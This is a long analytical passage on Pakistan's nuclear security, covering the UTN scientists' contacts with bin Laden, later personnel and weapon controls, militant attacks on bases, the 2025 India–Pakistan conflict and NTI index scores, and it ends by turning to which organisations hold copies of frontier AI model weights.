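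According to the investigators, bin Laden said he had, or could get, some radiological material through the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, a militant group. Mahmood and Majeed told him nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it. They insisted the rest of the conversation had been "academic" and that they had handed over no material or specific plans. Other Pakistani officials told the same newspaper that the two men had answered bin Laden's technical questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in detail.

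The American version differs slightly. The White House fact sheet *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001) describes a follow-up meeting at which one of bin Laden's associates said he had nuclear material and asked how to make a weapon with it. Mahmood then explained the infrastructure needed for a weapons programme and the effects of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) adds that they discussed details of bomb design and how to build a radiological device, or "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

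Mahmood gave a more innocent account. In March 2002 he said he had asked bin Laden for 3 million dollars for development projects and that they had not discussed nuclear weapons. He said bin Laden had refused, saying his accounts were frozen. In another interview, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Mahmood said he had wanted the money for a technical college in Kabul. But his son Azim gave a different account in an Associated Press interview, which the Lawrence Journal-World published as *Bin Laden sought Pakistani's help to make nuclear weapons*. Azim said that bin Laden had asked how to make a nuclear bomb and whether Mahmood would help, and that his father had refused and warned bin Laden it was "not child's play". Azim was trying to clear his father, yet he contradicted his father's claim that they had not discussed nuclear weapons, so they very probably did.

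The value of the advice is harder to judge. A group in Afghanistan that was given a description of the infrastructure behind a bomb would mostly learn what it could not build. A senior Pakistani atomic energy official similarly said that such work takes dozens of people and millions of dollars. Albright and Higgins took the advice more seriously, because a "road map" shows a beginner which steps come first, what equipment to look for and who sells it. Mahmood had also managed a large project that depended on secret imports, and he knew other scientists he could recruit. Pakistan argued that men who had not built weapons had nothing useful to offer, which Albright and Higgins thought was an especially weak defence.

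Still, they concluded that the scientists' help would not have enabled al-Qaeda to make a weapon by October 2001, even if it had obtained enough HEU or plutonium. They knew of no public information that any nuclear material or equipment had been transferred. The Combating Terrorism Center's review goes further and finds no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear effort went beyond talk. Albright (2002), writing alone a few months later, judged that the group would probably have acquired nuclear weapons eventually had it been able to stay in Afghanistan.

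These judgements are compatible, since one describes what al-Qaeda had done and the other what it might have done with more time. Albright's forecast is the weaker one, because he and Higgins had argued that for many years al-Qaeda would need to get its HEU or plutonium from abroad, and no confirmed sale to it has come to light. Still, a friendly government and a charity that could import machinery would have given al-Qaeda advantages that few terrorist groups have had, which is why researchers still discuss the case. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) cites the scientists among the discoveries that showed the extent of the group's ambitions.

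### The investigation

Pakistan detained Mahmood, Majeed and reportedly the rest of UTN's board on 23 October 2001, at American request. Five days later Dawn reported that the security agencies had cleared Mahmood and let him go. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, complained in his memoirs that the interrogators had treated the men "deferentially", as respected members of Pakistani society. According to Dawn's summary of the book, another Western intelligence service then reopened the case by telling the CIA that the scientists had sat around a campfire with al-Qaeda officials and discussed how to build a nuclear device.

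More evidence came from Kabul after the Taliban abandoned it in mid-November. The White House says that searches of UTN's offices there found papers on basic nuclear physics and a plan to kidnap an American attaché. Reporters found whiteboard drawings that seemed to show balloons spreading anthrax or cyanide. They also found hundreds of copies of a leaflet accusing the United States of preparing germ warfare against Muslims, so some of the anthrax papers may reflect fear of an attack rather than plans for one. Journalists seem to have been among the first into the main house, which makes it harder to tell who left what there.

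When interrogators confronted them with this, Mahmood and Majeed changed their story and admitted to long discussions about weapons. On 20 December President Bush froze the assets of UTN and three of its directors, and the United Nations and Pakistan later did the same. Mantell reports that the Pakistani authorities at first saw no sign that the men had passed on nuclear information. By January 2002 the authorities had concluded that both men had broken their oath of secrecy, an offence that could have meant seven years in prison.

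But Pakistan did not prosecute them. According to press reports, it feared further embarrassment and did not want nuclear secrets coming out in court. It kept the two men under something close to house arrest, with limits on their travel and communications. Mahmood had failed about half a dozen lie detector tests, which he blamed on his age and blood pressure. Lie detectors are unreliable, so the results do not show whether he was hiding anything. After months of work, American officials still had no definitive explanation of what UTN had been doing, and no court tested the evidence.

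Mahmood and Majeed may not have been the only Pakistani nuclear scientists in contact with the Taliban and al-Qaeda. USA Today reported that the two groups had approached at least ten in two years, and that several had agreed on condition that their government approved. The CIA also wanted to question two men with long experience at secret weapons sites. Pakistan replied that they were in Myanmar on a research project and that it did not want to interrupt their work. These reports rely mainly on unnamed officials. Pakistani officials also said they refused because they thought the Americans were using the questioning to learn about the weapons programme.

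### The new controls

Pakistan had begun to centralise control before the case came out. It formed the SPD in 1999 and the National Command Authority (NCA), the body that decides on nuclear weapons, in 2000. As of 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, the prime minister chaired the NCA, whose members included four other ministers and the commanders of the army, navy and air force. One of its committees dealt with using the weapons and another with the laboratories that develop them. The SPD, under an army general, acted as secretariat and drew up plans for moving, deploying and using weapons.

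This gave someone the authority to ask senior scientists what they were doing. It did not work at once, since A.Q. Khan's network kept trading until 2004. Mahmood had already left government service when the NCA was set up.

The SPD also has its own guards. The Congressional Research Service puts their number at 10,000, under a two-star general, and quotes an SPD official who put the security and intelligence divisions together at more than 25,000. A large force helps against an armed attack, but it also adds thousands of insiders to vet, and some of the thieves in the Russian thefts were guards.

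To vet staff, the SPD created two matching schemes in about 2003 and 2004, a Personnel Reliability Program for the military and a Human Reliability Program for civilians. Feroz Khan says the SPD reviews clearances every year, half-year or quarter, tracks officials' movements, and has counter-intelligence teams watching staff from day to day. He doesn't describe the tests, but he lists the motives that worry the managers: money, politics, grudges, jealousy, psychiatric illness, spying for another country and religious fanaticism. Inspectors also make regular and surprise visits to tally the material a plant produces and wastes. Khan concedes that a clever thief could work out how much missing material would trigger an alarm and steal less than that, which is roughly how Smirnov kept his thefts at Luch from showing up in the accounts.

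Pakistan also requires two people, and in some cases three, to authenticate a launch code, so one officer cannot fire a weapon alone. Former Pakistani officers say the country has developed its own version of permissive action links (PALs), locks that require a code before a weapon will detonate. These locks make a stolen weapon hard to set off, but they do not stop a thief from taking it apart for its uranium.

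Pakistan is also thought to keep its weapons in pieces. The US Defense Department judged in 2001 that it "probably" did so, and the scientist Samar Mubarakmand said in 2016 that each weapon's parts were in three or four different places. A thief who broke into one store would not find a complete weapon. But, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the core of an unassembled weapon may be easier to remove, and separate storage means more places to guard.

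The core is also the most important part. A Pakistani uranium warhead reportedly contains 15 to 20 kilograms of HEU. At 90 percent enrichment, that is 13.5 to 18 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 54 to 72 percent of the IAEA's significant quantity but clearly enough for experts to make a bomb. One core would hold at least about ten times as much HEU as Smirnov stole, but cores, like warheads, are easy to count.

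Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from Pakistan itself, as the table shows.

| Control | Main purpose | Basis of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NCA and SPD | To stop scientists and officers acting on their own | Official statements and a law of 2010 |
| Guard force | To stop attack and theft | Pakistani officials for its latest size; American officials have praised it in general terms |
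| Reliability programmes | To find untrustworthy staff | Pakistani officials; the top US officer said in 2009 that they must keep improving |
| Material tallies | To reveal slow theft | A former Pakistani official only |
| Two- or three-person rule | To stop one person using a weapon | Current and former Pakistani officials only |
| Coded locks | To make a stolen weapon unusable | Current and former Pakistani officials only |
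| Separate storage | To prevent theft of a complete weapon | A US estimate of 2001 and a Pakistani scientist |

American officials have usually said they are confident in Pakistani nuclear security. Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, also told the Senate in 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know". The officials' confidence is useful as a judgement about the people in charge, but it can't confirm that a particular lock or rule works.

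### American help and the closed sites

The United States offered to help Pakistan secure its weapons soon after September 2001. The usual estimate is that it spent about 100 million dollars, a figure the Combating Terrorism Center takes from the New York Times. Congress authorised four times as much for the first year of the Nunn-Lugar programme.

Much of the American help was training. Feroz Khan says the SPD accepted courses from American nuclear laboratories but turned down technology it considered intrusive. Khalid Banuri, another SPD official, also mentioned "some rudimentary equipment". According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Americans also gave advice on physical security, staff reliability and preventing unauthorised use. They helped with radiation detectors at border crossings, and Pakistan was the second-largest recipient of American aid for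 export controls between 2003 and 2006. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the US Department of Energy, admitted there was little transparency about how Pakistan spent the money, but still thought it "money well spent".

Sharing coded locks was a problem for both the United States and Pakistan. American law restricts sharing them with countries that, like Pakistan, have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fitting them would have required Pakistan to reveal details of its weapon designs. Feroz Khan adds that a country with reliable locks may be more willing to send weapons to its forces, where they are more exposed.

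Pakistan would not let Americans visit its weapons sites, which Banuri called a "red line". In 2001 its leaders were unsure whether the United States might bomb their nuclear sites if they refused to turn against the Taliban, and President Musharraf reportedly moved the arsenal to at least six secret locations. In January 2005 Condoleezza Rice, about to become secretary of state, told the Senate that Washington had noted the problem of Pakistan's weapons in the event of an Islamist coup and was "prepared to try to deal with it". Many Pakistanis took such remarks to mean that the United States planned to seize the weapons. A government with that fear would have seen more risk in showing an American adviser where the weapons were than in leaving the sites with weak physical security.

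Because Pakistan refused visits, nobody from outside could check the results. If a Pakistani storage site had faults like the window gratings that American experts found in Russia, the Americans who had paid for its managers' training would not have known.

### Screening for ideology

A reliability programme can look for debts, drinking or unexplained travel, which leave some trace. Beliefs are harder to judge, partly because so many people who hold them will never act on them. Opposition to the test ban treaty, for example, was widespread in Pakistan, and Mahmood's religious mentor, the pro-Taliban preacher Israr Ahmad, had received the same state honour as Mahmood. If the SPD had removed everyone who was devout, admired such a preacher or distrusted the United States, it might have lost much of its staff without finding the few who were dangerous.

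Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people hold sensitive posts and ten of them would help militants. A review that catches 80 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else will, on average, flag eight sympathisers and about 500 harmless colleagues. It will miss the other two sympathisers. The chance that it catches all ten is about 11 percent (0.8 to the power of 10). A second review would raise this to 66 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably would not be, because quarterly reviews give a man practice at hiding his opinions, and if he can hide them from one panel he can hide them from the next.

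The screening's error rates are unknown, and counting dismissals would not reveal them. Many dismissals could mean that the screening works well, that the staff include many extremists, or that the screeners are removing harmless people. The count also omits the extremists whom the screening missed, who usually come to light only when they act. In January 2011 one of the police guards protecting Salmaan Taseer, the governor of Punjab, shot him dead, and the killing raised doubts about how well Pakistan vets its security staff in general.

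Mahmood is an awkward example of a screening failure, because the authorities noticed his views and moved him away from Khushab for them more than two years before the August 2001 meeting. He lost his access to plutonium but kept his knowledge, and a family friend said that he felt betrayed. He founded UTN about fifteen months after the transfer. Dismissal therefore protects well against theft but poorly against the passing on of knowledge, which may become more likely if the dismissed man has a grievance and free time. Pakistan dealt with part of this problem in the National Command Authority Act of 2010, which covers retired as well as serving staff. The act lets the SPD investigate suspicious conduct and sets prison terms of up to 25 years for leaking secrets.

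For weapons and material, requiring two people to act together partly compensates for failures in screening. If two of the 10,000 staff are undetected sympathisers and the duty roster is random, the chance that they make up any given pair is about one in 50 million. The chance is much higher if they know each other and can arrange their shifts. The rule cannot cover conversations, so Mahmood could tell bin Laden what he knew without needing a colleague's code.

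## Attacks on Pakistani bases and the dispute over the arsenal, 2007 to 2026

A two-person rule can stop a lone insider, but it does little against gunmen who have learned from insiders where the cameras don't reach. Between 2007 and 2014, militants attacked a series of Pakistani military sites, and in at least three cases serving or former members of the armed forces took part. There is no public evidence that any attacker got near a nuclear weapon. Critics and defenders of Pakistan's controls have argued ever since about whether its nuclear sites would have withstood the same attackers.

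The attacks grew out of Pakistan's break with militants it had once supported. The army had backed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan and Kashmir, and after September 2001 the United States pressed it to fight some of them. Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016) write in *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal* that this hurt morale. Local clerics refused to conduct funeral prayers for dead soldiers, junior men asked why they were attacking their ideological comrades, and some units reportedly refused to confront the Taliban in 2010. The army's main opponent at home was the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of militant groups formed in 2007.

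### Seven attacks

Pakistan doesn't disclose where it keeps its warheads, so the last column of the table rests on outside suspicion and official denials.

| Target | Attackers | Evidence of inside help | What they reached | Nuclear assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha air base, November 2007 | A suicide bomber on a motorcycle | None public | An air force bus near the base | Suspected at or near the base |
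| Kamra air force complex, December 2007 | A suicide car bomber | None public | A bus carrying children of air force staff | Suspected; the military denied it |
| Wah ordnance factories, August 2008 | Two suicide bombers from the Pakistani Taliban | None public | Factory gates at a change of shift; more than 60 people died | Weapon fabrication suspected elsewhere in Wah |
| Army headquarters, Rawalpindi, October 2009 | About ten Pakistani Taliban gunmen in army uniform | The leader had served in the Army Medical Corps | The compound, where they held hostages for most of a day | None known |
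| Mehran naval base, Karachi, May 2011 | Between six and twenty Pakistani Taliban gunmen | Arrest of a former navy commando; naval officials told parliament that insiders were involved | The base, for up to 18 hours; they destroyed two patrol aircraft | None known |
| Kamra again, August 2012 | Nine Pakistani Taliban gunmen in uniform | Suspected only | The airfield, where they hit a radar surveillance aircraft | Suspected; the air force denied it |
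| Frigate Zulfiqar, Karachi, September 2014 | Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch | Serving and former naval personnel took part | The naval dockyard; accounts differ on whether they boarded the ship | None known |

The bombings of 2007 and 2008 became famous as attacks on nuclear sites largely because of Shaun Gregory, a British specialist on Pakistani security. His 2009 article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal described Sargodha as a nuclear missile storage site, Kamra as a nuclear air base and Wah as one of the main places where Pakistan assembles its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military replied that it kept no nuclear weapons at the places he named. Gregory may well be right about what the sites are for. Hoodbhoy and Mian also place nuclear weapon fabrication at Wah, a military city with a large conventional arms industry, and cite analysts who suspect that weapons are stored at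 or near several major air bases. But the three attacks show little more than that militants could kill people who worked at such places. Bombing a school bus outside an air base, for example, does not test the security of anything inside it.

The later attacks are better evidence because the gunmen got in. At Mehran they climbed the perimeter fence and reached the main base through a blind spot in the camera coverage, which suggests someone had told them the layout. They then held off hundreds of security personnel, including elite commandos. Bombers also struck regional offices of ISI, the military intelligence agency, in four cities. The locations were largely secret, and insiders had apparently revealed them. Pakistan also relies partly on secrecy to protect its nuclear warheads, which doesn't protect them from people who work at the sites.

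The attackers in the Zulfiqar case were insiders. Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch said the attackers had meant to take over the frigate and fire its missiles at American warships. According to press reports, a naval court later sentenced five officers to death. The plot failed, but it was the only one of the seven that aimed to capture a major weapon rather than destroy things or kill people.

Because of this difference, the attacks are limited evidence that militants could steal nuclear material. A squad that expects to die needs only a way in, while one stealing a warhead or a container of HEU must also find it, open the store, load a vehicle and escape the soldiers in the district. The attackers at Mehran had hours inside, but by then the base was surrounded. The raids showed that militants could manage the first part of a theft at an ordinary base, but nobody has seen them attempt the rest.

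### Whether nuclear sites are guarded any better

Heavily defended military sites fell to small groups with inside help, and critics infer that a nuclear site could fall too. Gregory added that Pakistan had built much of its nuclear complex in the north and west to keep it away from India, which put many sites close to the areas where the Taliban were strongest. Hoodbhoy and Mian similarly argue that spreading the sites out makes it harder for a foreign air force to destroy them all but gives the state more places to defend against its own citizens.

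Pakistani officials reply that the navy's security at Mehran is a poor guide to nuclear security, because the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) has its own guards and intelligence staff. Feroz Khan, the former SPD director, describes hardened silos at secret locations, infrared and motion sensors, and rapid reaction forces nearby. In its statement to the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, Pakistan also mentioned a "specially trained Special Response Force" and exercises to test its forces.

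The reply is good but limited. A camera blind spot at a naval air station is not evidence of one at a warhead store, just as the unlocked store at a Russian shipyard was weak evidence about security at the Defence Ministry's warhead depots.

But separate guards help less if they come from the same army and share its internal splits. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the SPD for its first 14 years, said in 2015 that the SPD "is not an island" and was part of the larger military. More than a hundred senior officers serve as its key staff. Hoodbhoy and Mian think the army itself is split between a mainstream that defends the borders and its own privileges, and a leaderless minority that wants a state governed by Islamic law. If they are right, a new guard force with its own chain of command would still recruit some of that minority.

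They also distrust official assurances, with some reason. In 2008 President Musharraf compared the SPD to an army unit and challenged anyone to take a single bullet from such a unit. Two weeks later Taliban fighters captured four military trucks, some of them carrying ammunition. The army recovered the trucks but not the cargo. The episode mostly undermines Musharraf's comparison, since a convoy on a road is much easier to rob than a silo, but it is more worrying for weapons in transit.

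American officials have publicly sided with Pakistan. President Obama said in April 2009 that he was confident the arsenal would stay out of militant hands, and Admiral Mullen said in 2011 that controls looked tight enough to defeat infiltrators. In 2014 a former Obama administration official called the chance of terrorists getting a weapon or material from a Pakistani facility "very low". Even India's national security adviser, M. K. Narayanan, called the arsenal safe, though Indian officials voiced concern after the Mehran attack.

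These statements carry some weight, particularly Narayanan's, since an Indian official gains nothing by flattering Pakistan, but they rest on little evidence. Senator Joseph Lieberman said he was reassured after a briefing by the SPD, the body whose work was in question. In 2013 the Washington Post reported on secret files leaked by Edward Snowden, in which the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, listed the security of Pakistan's weapons and material among the most critical gaps in American knowledge.

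### Sympathisers in uniform

The second dispute is about the vetting of staff. According to Hoodbhoy and Mian, applicants to nuclear institutions reportedly have to disclose their sect within Sunni Islam, any spiritual leader, the mosque where they pray on Fridays and who leads the prayers there, how often they pray each day, and whether they belong to a religious party. Shia applicants have to tick "any other", and seem to be unwelcome. Hoodbhoy and Mian argue that no such questionnaire can separate a devout man who obeys the law from one who thinks his faith permits violence.

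Feroz Khan's answer is that "the system knows how to distinguish" a fundamentalist from someone who is merely pious. The one example a senior SPD officer gave a reporter offers little support for this claim. The SPD had dismissed an employee for handing out pamphlets of an ultraconservative party and coaxing colleagues to its rallies at a local mosque. He had broken no law and hidden nothing. The screening that caught him could still miss an employee who kept such views to himself.

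Several officers hid their views for years. In 1995 the authorities arrested Major General Zahirul Islam Abbasi and 38 other officers over a coup plot. Army and air force men tried twice to kill Musharraf in 2003. In 2012 a court martial convicted Brigadier Ali Khan and four others of links to Hizb-ut-Tahrir, a radical organisation that wants a global caliphate. Khan's strong professional record and his family's three generations of military service would have counted in his favour in an ordinary background check.

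Abbasi and Ali Khan had reached high rank before counter-intelligence officers caught them, which shows that years of contact with superiors and colleagues did not reliably expose an extremist. These cases can still be read as successes because the plotters were caught, and they come from the regular forces, not the SPD. But the SPD's reviewers have no obviously better way to identify extremists, and some may have extremist sympathies themselves. Hoodbhoy and Mian ask who chooses the officers who decide on security clearances, and nobody outside the SPD can answer.

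The defenders' case, though, depends on several layers of security failing independently, not on perfect screening. If they do, one sympathiser can't open a store, silence an alarm and call off the reaction force. But an outside group could make two layers fail together by recruiting one man who knows the guard schedule and another who controls a gate. That is harder than finding a single disgruntled employee, but the Zulfiqar plotters brought several naval men into one conspiracy before anyone stopped them.

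### Short-range weapons and dispersal

In April 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a road-mobile missile with a range of 60 kilometres, intended to stop an Indian armoured attack. To be useful, it would have to be near the front before the attack came, whereas both sides of the argument so far have assumed that the weapons are kept in guarded stores.

Hoodbhoy and Mian explain that Pakistan designed its early warheads for aircraft and large ballistic missiles, so they could be fairly heavy, and the SPD could store them separately from the aircraft and missiles. Battlefield and cruise missiles need lighter, more compact warheads, which Pakistan may have to fit in advance. As it spreads more of these weapons over large areas, junior commanders may need more authority over them. The army would then have to return all of them to central control after the crisis.

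Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, thought Pakistan would have to move even its older weapons in a crisis. He argued, in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that satellites can locate Pakistan's main storage sites and missile bases, so leaving everything there would invite India to destroy it. Moving weapons protects them from India but leaves them with fewer guards and more exposed to insiders.

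American officials agreed with the critics on this point. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate in March 2016 that she was confident in Pakistani nuclear security in general, but that battlefield weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed.

Pakistan says it hasn't deployed them, and a former Pakistani official said the same in July 2016. Kidwai said in 2015 that the National Command Authority and the SPD kept operational control of all weapons and had delegated only day-to-day administration to the armed services. It is also somewhat reassuring that no reports emerged of Pakistan fitting warheads to missiles or aircraft during the high alerts of 2001 and 2002. But the Nasr did not exist then, and heavier, longer-range weapons could be kept further back.

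Dispersal is probably the critics' best argument, because escorting many launchers at once would stretch the SPD's guards even if they were careful and loyal. The danger is slightly reduced, though, because a warhead as compact as the Nasr's probably uses plutonium. An estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts the plutonium in a Pakistani warhead at 4 to 6 kilograms, or 50 to 75 percent of a significant quantity. Hoodbhoy and Mian think that a small group without much expertise could build a crude bomb from stolen HEU, but might be able to use plutonium only to scatter radioactivity. Thieves who took a Nasr warhead and couldn't defeat its locks might therefore not know how to build a bomb from its plutonium.

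### What the lack of known thefts proves

Defenders often point out that, as far as anyone knows, Pakistan has never lost a weapon or any bomb material. Hoodbhoy and Mian concede that they know of no attack on a nuclear facility to seize a weapon, and of no credible evidence that militants have obtained weapons material.

How much this proves depends on how likely outsiders were to hear of a theft. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a theft has happened. If 90 percent of thefts would become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If only 10 percent would, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

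The Russian record allows a rough comparison. Potter and Sokova counted ten significant cases from 1992 to 1995, when the former Soviet complex had some forty sites with weapons-usable material, or one known case for every 16 site-years. Pakistan has about five publicly identified sites that make or process such material, excluding warhead stores, which gives 125 site-years over the 25 years since 2001. If these sites had leaked as often as Russian sites did in the worst years, and leaks were as likely to become known, about eight cases should have surfaced. The chance of hearing of none would be less than one in a thousand.

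But news of a Pakistani theft might not get out as easily. Russian courts tried some of the thieves in public, reporters interviewed them, and German and Czech police made several of the seizures. A Pakistani who talks about nuclear secrets risks a long prison term. His government also has a strong reason to hide a theft, because it has long feared that the United States would try to seize the weapons. If a Pakistani theft were only a tenth as likely to surface, outsiders should expect to hear of fewer than one theft, and the chance of hearing of none would rise to about 46 percent.

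The comparison also changes if thefts depend on the amount of material rather than the number of sites. Pakistan had about 3 tonnes of weapons-grade HEU and 200 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2014, while the Soviet successor states had well over a thousand tonnes. On that basis, we should expect no reported thefts from Pakistan even if it guarded each tonne as badly as Russia did. Counting sites seems the better method, because Smirnov's opportunity came from his job at the scales, not from the size of the national stock. Still, the result depends so heavily on the assumptions that it supports only a modest conclusion. Pakistani plants have probably not leaked material as freely as Russian ones did after 1991, though a few hundred grams could be missing without anyone outside knowing.

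A missing warhead would be much harder to hide, since it would set off a large search involving many soldiers. The clean record is therefore stronger evidence for complete weapons, at least in peacetime. It is very little help in judging the risk of a disaster that would happen only under conditions Pakistan has rarely faced, such as a split in the army or a war that scatters warheads across the Punjab. Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in the Obama White House, said in 2011 that he thought Pakistan had good programmes in place but feared they might break down if the society around them did.

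### The conflict of May 2025

Part of Krepon's scenario came true in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days. On the last day India hit several air bases, including Sargodha and Nur Khan, a base in Rawalpindi close to the SPD's headquarters.

SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, called the fighting between India and Pakistan "an unusually severe military crisis". According to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), the institute judged that India had struck air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles" and that both governments took steps to avoid escalation. It also found that the two countries had combined cyber operations with active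 fighting for the first time.

A base has a "nuclear-related role" if its aircraft or missiles could carry nuclear weapons, even if the warheads are kept somewhere else. There is no public evidence that India hit a warhead or that Pakistan moved any, though Pakistan would have had good reason to keep a movement secret. Pakistani officials said on 10 May that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. The conflict therefore can't settle the argument about dispersal. It does show that India is willing to bomb bases of this kind, which gives Pakistan a stronger incentive to move weapons early next time.

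A rumour soon spread on social media that an Indian strike had hit a store under the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and caused a radiation leak. The Indian air force denied striking the hills. The IAEA said that, based on the information available to it, there had been no leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan.

The IAEA's answer is good reason to reject the rumour, since a serious release would probably have shown up on monitors in neighbouring countries. It doesn't rule out theft, because the agency inspects Pakistan's civilian power reactors but not its weapons sites, and a warhead that soldiers drove away on a lorry would release no radiation.

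### The arsenal in 2026

SIPRI estimated that Pakistan had 170 warheads in January 2026, unchanged from the year before, and that India had 190, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. Hoodbhoy and Mian had put the Pakistani total at about 130 at the end of 2014, after almost tenfold growth since 2000. They thought it might soon rise faster as new plutonium reactors came into use. On these figures, growth has instead slowed from about eight warheads a year to fewer than four. Kidwai had said in 2015 that numbers would not rise significantly over the next 10 to 15 years. The estimated increase of about 30 percent since 2014 falls between his forecast and theirs.

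The risk of theft may depend less on the number of warheads than on where they are and how much fissile material exists outside them. SIPRI noted that Pakistan kept accumulating fissile material and developing new delivery systems in 2025. Each year's production passes through plants in bulk form, which makes a slow theft easiest to hide there.

The published estimate of 170 Pakistani warheads also would not change if one were stolen. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, base their estimates mainly on what they can observe of each country's forces and on the plutonium and HEU it has probably produced. They add that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open.

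### How the NTI Index scores Pakistan

NTI tries to measure the risk of theft itself in its Nuclear Security Index, using publicly available information. Its researchers answer a fixed set of questions about each country, such as whether its rules require certain protections or how likely terrorists are to disrupt business. They convert the answers into indicators scored from 0 to 100, with 100 the most favourable, and combine these into five category scores and an overall score. The table compares the figures printed in the 2020 and 2023 editions.

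| Category | 2020 | 2023 | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | 19 | 19 | Amount of material, number of sites, whether stocks are growing |
| Security and control measures | 57 | 57 | Protection, accounting, insider prevention, transport, response, cybersecurity, culture |
| Global norms | 45 | 44 | Treaties, voluntary commitments, assurances to other states |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | 89 | 100 | National laws and a regulator |
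| Risk environment | 16 | 21 | Political stability, governance, corruption, terrorism and organised crime |
| Overall | 47 | 49 | Weighted combination |

Pakistan scored 49 points and ranked nineteenth of the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, one place below Russia. Dawn's *Pakistan's nuclear security ranking upgraded* lists the three countries below Pakistan as India with 40 points, Iran with 29 and North Korea with 18.

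The score of 21 for risk environment is the average of four indicators: 25 for political stability, 13 for effective governance, 25 for corruption and 20 for illicit activities by non-state actors. NTI reported this as a rise of eight points since 2020, which implies an earlier score of 13, but the NTI (2020) profile gave 16. The difference comes from the 2020 governance score, which was originally 25, while the later profile implies 13. NTI evidently revised its older figures, so comparing the two printed editions understates the improvement.

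Pakistan's apparent progress from 2020 to 2023 came from full marks for its nuclear security legislation and a better score for its surroundings, even though NTI still rated the likelihood of disruptive terrorist attacks as "very high". Pakistan's score for security and control measures did not change.

The larger jump came in 2020, when Dawn's *Pakistan 'most improved' country on US nuclear security index* (2020) reported a gain of seven points. NTI credited new regulations, which had raised the score for security and control measures by 25 points, the second-largest rise in that category since the index began in 2012. DefenceTalk carried NTI's account of earlier gains, which also followed new rules, for physical protection in 2014 and cybersecurity in 2016. Such rules can change what guards do, but a country earns the same points whether or not its plants obey them.

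In 2023 Pakistan scored 100 for physical security during transport, although Krepon and Gottemoeller thought weapons were least safe when they left their stores. The score doesn't strictly contradict their view, because rules for shipping nuclear material in peacetime have little bearing on a convoy of missile launchers heading for the front. Pakistan scored only 27 for preventing insider threats, which is closer to the critics' view.

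Most of the weapons-usable material is also outside the civilian system, which the index can assess best. Pakistan scored 100 for having an independent regulator, but that regulator supervises civilian plants. The civilian sector switched its one sizeable HEU-fuelled research reactor to low-enriched uranium in 1992 and kept only a small amount of the old fuel. Scientists under the National Command Authority are responsible for the tonnes of HEU in the weapons programme, and no published inspection report covers that material.

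The executive summary of the September 2026 edition gives no score for Pakistan. The 49 and the 21 therefore describe 2023 and do not reflect the war with India or the latest militant violence. But some of the new findings probably apply to Pakistan. NTI concluded that measures against insiders remain weak or absent in most countries with nuclear material or facilities, and found that only 26 of 50 such countries and areas require nuclear workers to report suspicious behaviour.

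Pakistan has meanwhile become more violent. Deaths from terrorism rose by 45 percent to 1,081 in the year covered by the 2025 Global Terrorism Index, which ranked Pakistan the second most affected country in the world. By March 2026 it ranked first, according to Dawn's *Pakistan now worst victim of terrorism* (2026). This violence would tend to lower a risk environment score, but more bombings in border provinces do not by themselves mean that a warhead store is less secure.

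Pakistan has kept up some foreign contacts on nuclear security. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to global nuclear security cooperation* (2026) reported that Islamabad hosted a meeting of the IAEA's network of nuclear security training centres in November 2026, with participants from 49 countries. In May that year, American and Pakistani officials and experts discussed "fail-safe reviews", in which a government looks for faults that could lead to the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of its weapons. The reviewers should not run the forces they examine, and staff should not suffer for admitting a weakness. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) records that only a few people in Pakistan see the risks across the whole system from day to day.

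A review of this kind could find faults that an index built on public documents misses, such as a gate and an alarm that depend on the same officer. The participants also agreed that Pakistan would not have to report the results to anyone. If a review found such a fault and the SPD repaired it, Pakistan's nuclear security would improve without any change in its published score.

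## Who else holds frontier weights, and what has leaked, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders know which states own nuclear material and roughly how much, but nobody publishes a comparable list of who holds frontier model weights. An account of the holders has to rely on product announcements, press reports and occasional leaks.

A secondary holder is an organisation other than the developer that lawfully keeps a copy of a model's weights. Most organisations that use frontier models instead have hosted access. They send requests over a network, and the weights stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud provider. A developer can cut off a hosted user within minutes, but it cannot delete weights stored on another organisation's disks.

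### Cloud providers and overseas data centres

Apart from the developers themselves, the largest holders of frontier weights are probably the cloud companies. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. The provider's machines must have the weights loaded in memory to answer a customer's request, so there is a copy in the provider's building.

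A developer that stores its weights on a provider's machines can encrypt the file, keep control of the keys and forbid the provider's technicians to read the weights, even though they have physical access to the machines. Microsoft's position is different because an October 2025 agreement gives it rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Outsiders don't know how many copies each provider keeps, who holds the keys, or how many of the provider's staff could get at an unencrypted copy.

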